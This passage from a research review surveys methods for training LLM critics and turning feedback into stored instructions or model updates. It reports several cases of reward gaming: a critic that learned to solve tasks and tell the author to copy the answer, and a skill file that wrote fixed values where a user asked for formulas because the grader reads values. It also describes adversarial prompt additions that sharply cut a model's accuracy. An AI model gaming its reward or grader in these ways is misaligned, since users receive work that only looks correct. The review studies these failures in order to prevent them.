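| Larger critic (5 comparisons) | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger author (4 comparisons) | Same critique | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

The larger critics wrote better-looking critiques, but the authors followed them no more closely on average, and the revisions improved only slightly.

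One task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and conflict. The smaller critic suggested a few local changes, such as adding a former rival and showing how the hero's journey affected other people. The author made most of them. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. A judge rated this critique higher than the smaller critic's (9.00 against 8.33), but the author adopted only isolated pieces, and its score for following the critique fell from 8.75 to 3.50.

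A demanding critique can also require facts the author doesn't have. When the larger critic called for a report on quantum computing to cite named recent studies, the author added names, but its claims about those studies had weak support. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how common it is.

The experiment did not measure how much larger authors improve a draft without a critique, and they would probably improve it more than smaller authors anyway. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes that control. On 1,000 realistic examples, a large model fixed the problem a user had raised in 70% of cases without seeing the feedback and in 89% with it. A small model went from 26% to 53%, so the feedback helped it more, by 27 points compared with 19. The difference was larger on artificially damaged answers,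 where the small model gained about 35 points and the large model about 9.

Larger authors are therefore better at carrying out a critique, but they may need it less.

### A reward for comments that work

Since a good-looking critique may not help, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues reward the critic for the change it brings about. Their reward, TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), comes from a judge that reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision together. The judge, gpt-oss-120B, gives four scores from 1 to 10:

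1. Is the critique accurate, specific, important and possible to act on?
2. Did the author follow it?
3. Did the revision improve in the respect that the critique was about?
4. Do the critique and the revision still fit the original task?

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward and isn't an average of the other four scores. Its instructions reserve high scores for critiques that identify an important fault and lead to an improvement when the author follows them. The comment about the drug summary's introduction would therefore get a low score, even though the summary got better.

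Two simpler rewards can credit the wrong critique. Rewarding the quality of the revision would credit the comment about the introduction, while rewarding the quality of the critique alone would credit the ambitious redesign of the martial-arts story, even though the author couldn't carry it out.

The critic and the author then learn in turn:

1. The author writes a draft, and the critic writes four critiques of it.
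2. The author revises the draft once for each critique, and the judge scores the four results.
3. GRPO, the group-relative method described earlier, makes the better critiques more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The updated critic comments on another set of drafts, and the author revises them.
5. A judge that can't see the critiques compares each revision with its draft. Where the revision wins, the two become a preference pair for DPO, with the revision as the chosen output.
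6. The process starts again with the updated author.

All four critiques in step 2 concern the same draft and go to the same author, so the critic can't gain from an easy task or a capable author.

In step 5, the author learns to write something closer to the revision when given only the task. The researchers ran three rounds, each with 2,000 tasks for the critic and 2,000 pairs for the author. For comparison, they trained a critic once on 6,000 tasks and then the author once on 6,000 pairs.

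| Critic | Gain from one revision | Author's first-draft score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 1.49 | 75.41 |
| Trained on critique quality | 1.90 | 75.18 |
| Trained on quality of revision | 2.11 | 75.63 |
| Trained on TAIScore | 2.78 | 75.96 |
| Trained on TAIScore, alternating with author | Not reported | 76.72 |

All of these authors started at 72.33. The methods ranked similarly on tests of long-form writing and research reports, where the alternating method came first on every measure.

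The critics differ less in the last column than in the middle one. The untrained critic produced about 85% of the improvement that the TAIScore critic did (3.08 points against 3.63). One likely reason is that the filter in step 5 removes every critic's failed revisions, which hides some of the difference between critics. The experiment shows that relevant comments improve a revision. But the researchers didn't train an author on revisions written without a critique, so we can't tell how much the comments contribute to the trained author's first drafts.

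The comparison with the reward for better revisions has another weakness. That reward had three values: 1 for a better revision, 0.5 for an equal one and 0 for a worse one. If all four revisions beat the draft, all four critiques get the same reward and the critic learns nothing from the group. TAIScore has ten values, so it can still rank the critiques. Part of its advantage may come from this finer scale rather than from checking whether the author followed the critique.

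Alternation added another 0.76 points, but the gain could have come from updating the critic as the author changed, from training the author on revisions of its own latest drafts, or both. Repeating the same three author updates with a fixed critic would separate these effects.

### Checks by people and by another judge

Three university students compared the authors' answers to 50 writing tasks without knowing which system had written them. The majority preferred the author trained with TAIScore on 42 tasks and the original author on 3, with 5 ties. They also preferred the TAIScore author to the one trained with the untrained critic by 35 to 7, and the alternating version to the single-stage version by 36 to 5. These margins are much wider than one would expect from the benchmark scores. They support the method, although 50 tasks is a small sample.

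The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8, from a different developer, score 800 revisions that gpt-oss-120B had judged. When both judges preferred one of two critiques of the same draft, they agreed on which was better 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The judges also shared a top choice on 89.5% of drafts, but this was easier because ties could give each judge several top choices.

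All of these critiques came from Qwen3-8B before training, so the check shows that the reward was reasonable at the start, but not that another judge would rate the trained critic's improvements as highly. A critic, like an author, may learn to suit its judge's preferences.

### Rewards from tests and answer keys

When a task has a definite right answer, a critic can be trained without a judge. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic called CTRL to help with programming problems. They first had a model write critiques after seeing a program's test results, then trained the critic to write such critiques without seeing the results. In a second stage, they trained the critic with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if the author's revised program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise.

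The author model solved 7.88% of CodeContests, a set of competition problems, on its first attempt. The table shows the effect of one revision, in percentage points of all problems.

| Critic | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author itself | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36% |
| CTRL after the first stage | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36% |
| GPT-4o | 4.85 | 2.06 | 10.67% |
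| CTRL after both stages | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76% |

CTRL's critiques fixed about as many programs as GPT-4o's but broke fewer working ones. After only the first stage of training, in which it imitated good critiques, CTRL fixed more programs than self-critique did but also broke more, so imitation was not enough. With five rounds of critique from the fully trained critic, the success rate reached 16.24%. CTRL also improved programs written by GPT-4o, another case of a weaker critic helping a stronger author.

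In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a reward based only on the revised answer can make critics push for too few changes or too many. They trained critics on mathematics problems with several such rewards. With a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, the critics learned to leave answers alone, so they turned fewer right answers into wrong ones but improved little at fixing wrong ones. With a reward of 1 for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for preserving a right one, the critics fixed more errors but were more likely to make right answers wrong.

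The incentives help explain both habits. Suppose a critic thinks an answer has probability $p$ of being right. If it objects, the author fixes a wrong answer with probability $f$ and breaks a right one with probability $b$. Under the plain reward, objecting pays when

$$(1-p)f > pb$$

If the author breaks right answers three times as often as it fixes wrong ones, the critic should object only when $p$ is below 25%, so it may do better by not pointing out many errors. Under the second reward, the penalty for breaking a right answer is only 0.2, so the right-hand side becomes $0.2pb$. If $f$ and $b$ are equal, the critic should then object to any answer it thinks is less than 83% likely to be right, including many it believes are correct.

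Subtracting the draft's score from the revision's score doesn't solve this problem, because it lowers the reward for every critique of the same draft by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. In the experiment, critics trained with this reward were also timid.

Xi, Huang and colleagues' solution is to train the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic receives a reward of 1 for correctly judging whether the author's answer is right and 0 otherwise. In the second, it receives a reward when the author's revision is correct, plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, their 7-billion-parameter author model scored 45.7% alone and 58.4% after a revision with this critic, compared with 53.9% with a critic trained by the CTRL method. The new critic also judged 85.2% of answers correctly,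 compared with 71.4% for the CTRL critic.

The 12.7-point gain over the author alone includes the effect of a second attempt, so the comparison between critics is more informative. In tests with a smaller model, skipping the first stage reduced accuracy on MATH only from 48.6% to 47.6%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from rewarding correct verdicts at some point, rather than from doing so first.

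Meng and colleagues used a similar sequence for WebLoop, with a verdict on each requirement of a web page. For 15 updates, they rewarded only correct verdicts:

$$D = a_{\text{fail}} + a_{\text{pass}} - 1$$

Here $a_{\text{fail}}$ is the share of unmet requirements that the critic identifies as unmet, and $a_{\text{pass}}$ is the share of met requirements that it identifies as met. A critic that marks every requirement as unmet scores $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, however many faults the page has. After those updates, the reward became $H + 0.2D$, where $H$ is the average improvement over three revisions. This sequence reached 38.9% accuracy on WebGen-Bench, compared with 33.2% for rewarding verdicts alone, 34.6% for rewarding improvement alone, and 33.2% for rewarding both from the start. The order mattered more here than in the mathematics experiment, perhaps because the same model was both author and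 critic, so both were changing during training.

### Advice in the middle of a task

When an agent works over many steps, such as searching the web or talking to a customer, a critique after the last step comes too late to save the attempt. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a critic called Caddie to advise agents as they work. They stopped an agent at a random step, had the critic write 16 pieces of advice, and let the agent continue from that point separately with each one. For each piece of advice, the critic received a reward of 1 if the agent eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed, and training changed only the critic's weights.

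The researchers tested Caddie on MuSiQue, where an agent has to combine facts from several passages to answer a question. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, succeeded on 21.6% of attempts alone, 23.3% with Caddie's critic model before training, and 46.9% with the trained critic. The comparison between the two critics is the most useful, because both gave the agent extra text and a chance to reconsider.

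Caddie also helped agents it had never trained with. The score of Kimi K3, a much larger model, rose from 38.6% to 51.0%. When the agent had to search Wikipedia instead of a small set of passages, the gains were smaller, and one model's score changed by only 0.8 points.

The best advice depended on the agent's usual mistakes. On a web-search test, the small Qwen agent tended to stop searching too early and benefited most from suggestions about what to look up. A larger Qwen agent tended to keep searching after it had enough evidence and benefited most from advice to answer.

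A critic rewarded for the author's final success can solve the task itself and tell the author to copy the solution. If the solution is right and the author always copies it, the expected reward is 1, the maximum, so better advice can't earn more. Polezhaev and colleagues saw this happen on mathematics problems after a few hundred training steps. The critic had learned to do mathematics, and its advice would be of little use on a task it couldn't solve.

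The loophole is smaller when the agent still has to gather information, but it remains. On some web-search questions, Caddie's advice included the full final answer. This helped because the agent had already found the evidence and might otherwise have kept searching. But it also means a higher success rate doesn't always come from better explanations of what went wrong.

### Why a fixed critic goes stale

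A critic learns which comments help a particular author, but the author's mistakes change as it improves. Suppose the author of the sales export often leaves out the last day, and its critic learns to point this out. Once training has corrected the habit, the comment is useless and may even lead the author to add an extra day. The author might now make subtler mistakes that the critic has never learned to look for, such as assigning a late-night sale to the wrong date because of time zones.

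Polezhaev and colleagues measured this effect by training the MuSiQue agent directly until it stopped improving, which raised its success rate without a critic from 21.6% to 49.7%. Caddie had added 25.3 points to the original agent's success rate but added only 2.0 to the improved agent's. A new critic trained with the improved agent added 13.9 points, so the agent still made many mistakes that a critic could help correct, but Caddie couldn't help much with them.

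But when the improved agent had to search Wikipedia, the old critic added 4.8 points and the new one added 3.7. The new critic had no training in that setting, so this result doesn't rule out staleness. It shows that a critic's familiarity with the task can matter as much as its familiarity with the agent it critiques.

Li and colleagues collected failed attempts from early, middle and late in an author's training and had another model describe the cause of each. The most common causes shifted between phases in all four environments, although some persisted in the household and science tasks. When the researchers stopped their critic from learning, the author's final score on the science tasks fell from 82.9 to 68.6, below the 79.1 it reached with ordinary reinforcement learning and no critic. However, the frozen critic appears to have been the untrained starting model. If so, the drop reflects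 both the critic's lack of training and its inability to adapt as the author changed.

A critic that follows the author also needs a reward that works when the author is already good. Li and colleagues use

$$r = \ln\frac{1-s_0+0.1}{1-s_1+0.1}$$

where $s_0$ is the score of the first attempt and $s_1$ the score of the next, both from 0 to 1. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05. The researchers want the critic to pay attention to the last few faults in good work. GRPO cancels much of this difference, because it compares critiques of the same attempt and rescales their rewards. What remains is a stronger preference, within each group, for critiques that lead to a perfect or nearly perfect score. Replacing this reward with the plain difference in scores lowered the result on the shopping tasks from 90.0 to 86.7.

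Matching a critic to its author can matter even if neither is out of date. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues trained three copies of the same critic, each with a different author, and then used each copy to train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B raised that model's score by 3.63 points, while the critics trained with a smaller Qwen model and a small Llama model raised it by 2.75 and 2.29. Using gpt-oss-120B as the critic, with no critic training, raised it by 3.08, so a developer may be better off with a strong general critic than with one trained for the wrong author.

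The best critic isn't always the one closest to the author in training. Meng and colleagues paired authors and critics from three points in WebLoop's training, and every author, even the earliest, did best with the latest critic. In that experiment, extra training helped the critic more than matching the author's stage of training did. An old critic is worth replacing when its comments stop helping, which a developer can check by comparing revisions made with and without them.

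### Authors that ignore good advice

Even a correct critique doesn't help if the model receiving it doesn't use it. *Feedback Friction* (2025) studied models that resist external feedback. It ruled out several possible causes, including the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning, but didn't find a definite explanation. Changing how the model sampled its answers helped only modestly. The paper suggests training models to be more receptive to feedback and critics to give better guidance.

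ECHO's results support that suggestion. Li and colleagues had another model check whether each new attempt resolved the issue in the critique, leaving out unclear cases. The share of attempts that did rose from 75% early in training to 95% late in training on the shopping tasks, and from 75% to 90% on the science tasks. The critiques also changed during training, so the author may have become more likely to act on critiques, the critic may have learned to suggest changes the author could make, or both.

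WebLoop's failures had several causes, which is why a low rate of uptake needs investigation. In some cases the critic was wrong about the fault. In others it identified a real fault but didn't explain the repair well enough. There were also cases where the critic gave adequate instructions and the author implemented them badly, and only these call for a better author.

### Authors that accept bad advice

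In one customer-service test, a user asked to return a damaged bicycle and get the refund on the card used for the order. The agent had found the right card, a Mastercard, but an untrained critic then told it to send the refund to a Visa card. The agent followed this advice, the system rejected the return, and a person had to take over. With Caddie's advice, the agent completed the return correctly.

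Bad advice can make a capable agent perform worse than it would alone. In experiments by Polezhaev and colleagues, Kimi K3 succeeded on 38.6% of MuSiQue attempts by itself, but on only 30.2% when another copy of Kimi K3 acted as an untrained critic. This happened even though the agent's prompt told it to check advice against the evidence. Some of the drop may have come from wasted searches and a limit on how much text the agent could hold, rather than from false statements.

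As with self-correction, the risk grows with the quality of the first drafts, because there are more right answers to spoil. Xie and colleagues found this on MBPP+, a set of basic programming problems. The author got 77.8% right at the first attempt, or about 3.5 right programs for every wrong one, so accuracy would rise only if the critic fixed wrong programs at more than 3.5 times the rate at which it broke right ones. With GPT-4o as critic, the author fixed 17% of its wrong programs and broke 5% of its right ones, a ratio of only 3.2. Accuracy fell slightly, to 77.5%, and after five rounds it had fallen to 74.6%. With CTRL's critiques, the author fixed only 11% of its wrong programs but broke only 2% of its right ones, and accuracy rose to 78.8%.

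An author that acts on most comments could therefore be recognising good advice or obeying everything. ECHO recorded whether the author resolved the stated issue, but not whether the critic was right about it, so its results can't be used to distinguish the two. A better test would give the same author a mixture of correct comments and plausible false ones, and measure how often it acted on each kind.

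## How can feedback change later work without retraining the model?

Feedback can change later work if it is added to the author's stored instructions, but these are harder to write than a correction to one draft. A comment such as "Include the end date" makes sense beside the faulty line of a sales export. If the comment is saved as an instruction, the author reads it during a task the critic never saw, without the line, the draft or the critic's reasons. The new instruction also has to improve later drafts to succeed, whereas a revision only has to improve the current one.

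### Reflections on a failed attempt

Reflexion, a 2023 system from Shinn and colleagues, carries written feedback from one attempt to the next. An agent attempts a task, and an evaluator decides whether it succeeded. If it failed, a model reads the attempt and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The agent then reads its latest reflections, usually one to three, and tries again.

The researchers tested this on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home that the agent explores through text. The agent reflected whenever it kept repeating an action without effect or had taken more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of retries, it completed 130 tasks, while an agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round. On questions about Wikipedia passages, writing a reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than just showing the agent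 its previous attempt.

In Reflexion, the agent was always retrying a task it had just failed. A reflection such as "The mug is not in the fridge" would help on the retry but could mislead an agent in a different kitchen. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a lesson from one task helps with the next.

### Testing new prompts on other tasks

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, used written feedback to improve a prompt for tasks the author had not yet seen. Their method works as follows:

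1. The system scores the original prompt on a set of validation tasks and puts it in a pool.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool and has the author use it on a few training tasks.
3. It collects the author's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message or a list of unmet requirements.
4. A model reads all of this along with the prompt, works out which instructions led to the failures, and writes a new prompt.
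5. The author repeats the same few tasks with the new prompt. If the score rises, the system scores the prompt on all the validation tasks and adds it to the pool. Otherwise it discards the prompt.
6. When the budget of attempts runs out, the system returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

In step 2, GEPA chooses from the prompts that have the top score on at least one validation task, leaving out any prompt that another matches on every task and beats on at least one. If it always chose the best prompt so far, the search could get stuck making small changes to one idea. Suppose prompt A solves the first three of four tasks and prompt B solves only the fourth. B has a much lower average, but it stays in the pool because it may contain an instruction that A lacks. GEPA picks a prompt in proportion to the number of tasks on which it has the top score, so it would pick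 A three times in four and B once in four.

The choice of which prompts to revise made a large difference. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B as the author, GEPA improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

The main experiments used six tasks: finding facts across documents, checking claims, following instructions, protecting private information and solving two sets of mathematics problems. The table shows average scores.

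| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2, which tunes instructions and worked examples | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad, which revises prompts using written feedback | Not tested | 59.1 |
| GRPO, which changes the weights | 48.9 | Not tested |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA used about 3,900 attempts per task on average, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. GRPO still scored higher on the AIME mathematics problems, with 38.0 to GEPA's 32.0.

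One prompt that GEPA rewrote asks the author to write a second search query after reading a summary of the first results. The original prompt was a single sentence naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version tells the author to search for what the first results left out, without repeating the question. For example, if the summary has the population of one small parish but the question is about the whole region, the author should search for the region.

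Lessons like this can work for more than one model. Prompts that GEPA wrote using Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, more than the other prompt optimisers achieved using GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

### Adding entries instead of rewriting the file

GEPA has a model write a whole new prompt each time, which risks losing lessons once the prompt contains many of them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, which had a model rewrite its accumulated notes at every step. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the author's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the author had scored with no notes.

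A method called ACE divides the stored instructions into small entries. Each has an identifier, two counters and a short piece of content, such as a strategy or a common mistake. One model, the author, attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it. A second model, the critic, draws lessons from the attempt, and a third, the curator, turns them into new or corrected entries. An ordinary program then merges these into the file, so no model can condense the existing entries. The program also compares the entries' meanings and removes near-duplicates.

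The main test was AppWorld, where an agent writes code to complete tasks in simulated apps such as email. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, filled all three roles, so the author wasn't receiving knowledge from a stronger model. ACE raised the author's average score from 42.4 to 59.4, compared with 46.4 for GEPA and 46.0 when the author was shown solved examples. ACE needed 357 trial runs, while GEPA needed 1,434. A version of ACE with no separate critic and only one pass through the training tasks scored 55.1, so most of the gain didn't depend on a separate critic or repeated passes.

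ACE scored 57.2 on AppWorld even when its critic couldn't see correct solutions, because running the code showed whether it worked. Labelling terms in financial documents provides no such check. When ACE learned that task as it went along, without the correct labels, the labelling model's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Unreliable feedback can therefore make a file of lessons worse than having none.

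A later comparison with newer models partly supports ACE's advantage. In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 critique and edit instructions for two smaller models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. A simplified ACE improved on the starting instructions in seven of eight comparisons. GEPA improved on them in five, and the three where it didn't were all on AppWorld. But the researchers ran GEPA on its lightest setting, so a larger budget might have helped it.

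### Limiting each edit

Itemised entries protect the rest of the file from a rewrite, but a critic can still propose too many changes at once. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, limit the number of changes in each update. Their system improves a single skill file while the author's weights stay fixed:

1. The author attempts a batch of tasks, 40 by default, using the current file.
2. A second model, the optimiser, reads the failures and the successes in separate groups of eight. It proposes passages to add, delete or replace.
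3. The optimiser merges the proposals, resolves contradictions and ranks the remaining changes. It applies only the top few, starting with a limit of four and falling to two.
4. The author tries the edited file on held-out tasks, and the system keeps the edit only if the average score rises. (This can still let in an edit that breaks tasks the author used to get right, as Wang, Xia and colleagues point out in *SAGE* (2026).)
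5. If the score doesn't rise, the system stores the rejected changes and the resulting score. The optimiser reads this list for the rest of that pass through the training tasks, so it can avoid proposing the same thing again.
6. After the second and each later pass, the optimiser compares the author's work on the same 20 tasks under the old and new files. It writes longer-term advice in a protected part of the file that ordinary edits can't change.

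The optimiser also keeps private notes on which kinds of edits have worked, which the author never sees.

Yang and colleagues tested seven author models on up to six benchmarks, running some of the tests inside the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. SkillOpt had the best or joint-best score in all 52 combinations. With GPT-5.5 as the author and no coding agent, the average score rose from 58.8 without a skill file to 82.3 with SkillOpt. The average was about 74 with files written by human experts, about 73 with GEPA's prompts, and about 66 with a file that GPT-5.5 wrote in one attempt from a description of the task.

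The evidence for the individual features is less clear. Removing the limit on edits lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.0 points on three benchmarks, and removing the list of rejected edits lowered them by 1.6 to 4.6. But two results on the mathematics benchmark, apparently from the same settings with an edit limit of four, were 56.5 and 61.3, so differences of this size could be chance. Changing the limit from one edit to sixteen also had no consistent effect. Removing both the long-term advice and the optimiser's private notes caused the only large drop, from 77.5 to 55.0 on the spreadsheet benchmark, but made little difference on the other two.

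Some of the gains may also come from learning how a benchmark is scored. GPT-5.5's spreadsheet score rose from 41.8 to 80.7. One rule it learned was to write calculated values into cells instead of formulas, even when the request mentioned a formula, because the grader reads the values. A person who asked for a formula would probably want one, since a fixed value won't update when the data change.

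### What an update should record

Suppose an author writes research summaries, and critics attach these annotations to three different drafts:

- In a drug-trial summary, on "halves deaths": "The source reports this only for patients over 75."
- In a report on a school reading programme, on "raises scores by 12%": "This is the result for pupils who attended every session."
- In a memo about a customer survey, on "most customers want longer opening hours": "The survey went only to people who had complained."

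The subjects are unrelated, but each time the author applied a result for one group to a wider one. A good update would describe this shared mistake and keep enough information for someone to check the rule later.

| Part | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Comments | The three annotations, with links to the drafts |
| Rule | "Check which group the source measured. If a sentence suggests a wider group, name the one the source measured." |
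| When it applies | Summaries of studies, surveys and other data, unless the heading already names the group |
| Example | Change "The drug halves deaths" to "Among patients over 75, 4 in 1,000 died with the drug and 8 in 1,000 without it." |
| Tests | The three original tasks, a new study with a result for one group, and a study whose result covers everyone |
| Version | Version 12 of the file, with version 11 saved so that someone can restore it |

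A bad update would just store the three corrections:

- "In drug-trial summaries, say that the result is for patients over 75."
- "In reports on reading programmes, say that pupils attended every session."
- "In customer surveys, say that the customers had complained."

This wouldn't help with a fourth subject, such as a pay survey that covers only part-time workers. And if the next drug trial included adults of all ages, the author would add a false statement about patients over 75.

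The author needs to read only the rule, its conditions and the example. The other parts are for whoever maintains the file. Even good critics make mistakes, so if someone later finds that a comment was wrong, the links to the comments show which rules to reconsider. A rule based on a single comment may rest on an error. Three comments from different drafts are better evidence, although a critic that misunderstands a field's conventions can make the same mistake three times.

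The three original tasks test whether the author can now avoid its known mistakes, and the new study tests whether it can apply the lesson to new work. The study that covers everyone tests whether the author has started adding needless qualifications.

Existing systems keep some of this information. GEPA records which earlier prompt each new prompt came from, and SkillOpt logs whether it applied or skipped each edit. Vassilyev and colleagues tested a running record of what changed and why, which also lists suspected problems the optimiser hasn't yet confirmed.

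### Rules that are too narrow

A few comments rarely show how widely a lesson applies. GEPA first tests a new prompt on the same few tasks that led to it, so a prompt that only fixes those tasks can pass. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that prompts that pass this test don't always beat their predecessors on the full validation set.

AdaGEPA chooses feedback based on where the current prompt has done badly. It replaces at most one of the next three training examples with one that targets the weakness. On six benchmarks, this gave higher average validation scores than GEPA's random order for the same number of attempts. Choosing all three examples this way produced better prompts early in the search, but the advantage didn't reliably last, possibly because a batch of only hard cases gives too little information about what the prompt already does well.

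The number of examples can matter even more. When Yang and colleagues gave SkillOpt only one training example, the author scored 47.5 on the spreadsheet benchmark, compared with 78.0 with the full training set. The loss was smaller on the mathematics benchmark, where the author scored 59.1 with one example and 70.5 with the full set. With no skill file, it scored 37.6 in the main experiment. The mathematics questions often ask for the strongest true statement, and the author tended to choose a true but weaker one. A critic could see that mistake in a single answer, whereas spreadsheets can go wrong in many unrelated ways.

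Some failures shouldn't lead to a rule, because the author may have been unlucky on one attempt or may be unable to do the task. Vassilyev and colleagues had the critic classify each failure as a gap in the instructions, random variation or a task the author can't do. The critic also had to state the cause and what the instructions lacked. This beat ordinary ACE in seven of eight comparisons, without any extra attempts at the tasks.

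### Rules that are too broad

A rule that is right for the tasks it was learned from can be harmful when applied to other tasks. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, tested this with an agent that repaired programs with different types of fault, such as faulty boundary conditions or wrongly ordered results. After the agent learned a rule from boundary problems, the researchers compared applying it to every type of problem with applying it only to boundary problems. They reused the same recorded programs so that nothing else differed.

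With no updates, the average score on hidden tests was 0.775 out of 1. Applying the rule to every problem lowered the score to 0.713, while applying it only to boundary problems raised it to 0.816. In 27 longer runs with the problem types in random order, keeping a separate rule for each type scored 0.055 higher than no updates and 0.063 higher than a single shared rule, which means the shared rule did slightly worse than no updates.

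The setup exaggerates the problem somewhat. The agent could use only one 360-character instruction at a time, so a new shared rule replaced the original instruction, which may account for some of the loss. The benchmark also labelled each problem with its type. In ordinary use, without such labels, the author has to judge from the rule's conditions whether the rule applies, and will sometimes get this wrong.

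Detailed rules can also hurt performance on tasks that call for judgment. When Vassilyev and colleagues used ACE to teach GPT-5.4 Nano to rank chatbot answers, its accuracy fell from 67.2% to 62.7%. They suggest that the step-by-step rules interfered with the model's ordinary reasoning. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when the model tried each task three times and the critic could compare a success with a failure. A critic that sees only failures can easily attribute them to something that was also present in the successes.

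### Contradictions and growth

New rules can undo old ones. Vassilyev and colleagues followed 57 AppWorld tasks through 30 updates under several versions of their method. Every version solved each task at some point, but none solved them all with a single file, and the best file scored 93.0%. Some of this shortfall is chance variation between attempts, but the researchers also saw fixes for new problems overwrite strategies that had worked before.

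One remedy puts failed tasks back into later batches, so that the critic can check whether the author can do them yet. A second gives the editing model the record of past changes, so that it doesn't reverse an edit whose reason is no longer visible to it. The first improved on ACE alone in six of eight comparisons, and the second did so in five. The record of changes raised Gemini's score on the standard AppWorld tasks from 83.3% to 88.1%, a difference of only eight tasks.

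Merging lessons in batches can catch contradictions earlier. *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026) describes Trace2Skill, a system in which several models draw lessons from different attempts and then combine them in stages into one consistent set of files. SkillOpt instructs its optimiser to keep the better-supported of two conflicting proposals or to combine them.

Conflicting rules are often each right in different circumstances. If one critic asks for exact figures and another asks the author to round them, the update might say to give exact figures in tables and round them in the text. Keeping only one rule would bring back the complaint that led to the other.

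Even a consistent file can become too long. If critics produce 100 lessons a week and each takes 50 tokens, the file will grow by 260,000 tokens in a year. Removing duplicates slows this growth, and ACE's counters can identify entries that do more harm than good. But the counters depend on the author's own view of what helped, so it's safer to test the author with and without an entry before deleting it.

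Researchers disagree about how long the file should be. Agrawal and colleagues consider short prompts one of GEPA's strengths, while Zhang and colleagues argue that shortening the file discards details the author needs. SkillOpt's files were 379 to 1,995 tokens long after one to four accepted updates, so a short file can hold a lot of useful advice. However, Yang and colleagues didn't compare SkillOpt with ACE. The right length probably depends on the work. Zhang and colleagues say that a few general instructions are enough for some question-answering tasks, and that long files help most with complicated tools and specialised knowledge.

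Providers can store their processing of text that stays the same between requests and charge less to reuse it, which weakens the cost argument for keeping the input short. In one test of ACE with GPT-5.1, this applied to 91.8% of the input and cut the input's cost by 82.6%.

### Reading and editing the rules

People can read stored instructions and delete single entries, which Zhang and colleagues suggest could be a way to remove information that must be deleted for legal or privacy reasons. People would also need to check the original comments and saved versions for that information.

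People can't always predict a rule's effect by reading it. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for additions to a prompt that would make the model do worse. One addition, which mixed facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into ordinary instructions, cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME problems from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of giving its answer.

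Human review is better than automatic testing at catching rules that work for the wrong reason. SkillOpt's spreadsheet rule improved the score, so it would pass an automatic test. Someone who uses spreadsheets could see the problem and add a condition: "If the user asks for a formula, write the formula and check its result."

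## How can feedback be trained into the model?

Stored instructions help only while they are in the author's context, and they take up space there in every task. Training is meant to make them unnecessary, so that the author writes a better first draft on a new task without a critic or notes. Better first drafts are a stricter test than improvement after a critique, because an author can become very good at following advice and still need it every time.

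### Copying good revisions

The simplest method is to train the model to produce its revised answer directly. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) tried this on summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. A version of GPT-3 summarised each post, and a person described the summary's most important shortcoming. The model then wrote five revisions and picked the one it rated as following the feedback best. The researchers trained GPT-3 to write the chosen revision from the post alone.

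People preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time after it was trained on revised summaries, compared with 28.9% after training on human-written summaries and 27.3% after training on the unrevised summaries. Each of these three figures has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the gaps between them could be due to chance. The model that wrote the first summaries scored 22.5%, so training on unrevised summaries accounts for more than half of the gain.

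Feedback improved the revisions slightly. People preferred a revision to the first summary 59.4% of the time when the model revised without feedback and 63.9% when it had feedback. Choosing among five revisions raised this to 69.1%, so selection helped about as much as feedback did. Only the largest models could use feedback, as in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an earlier version of the work. When told to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter one 8.2%.

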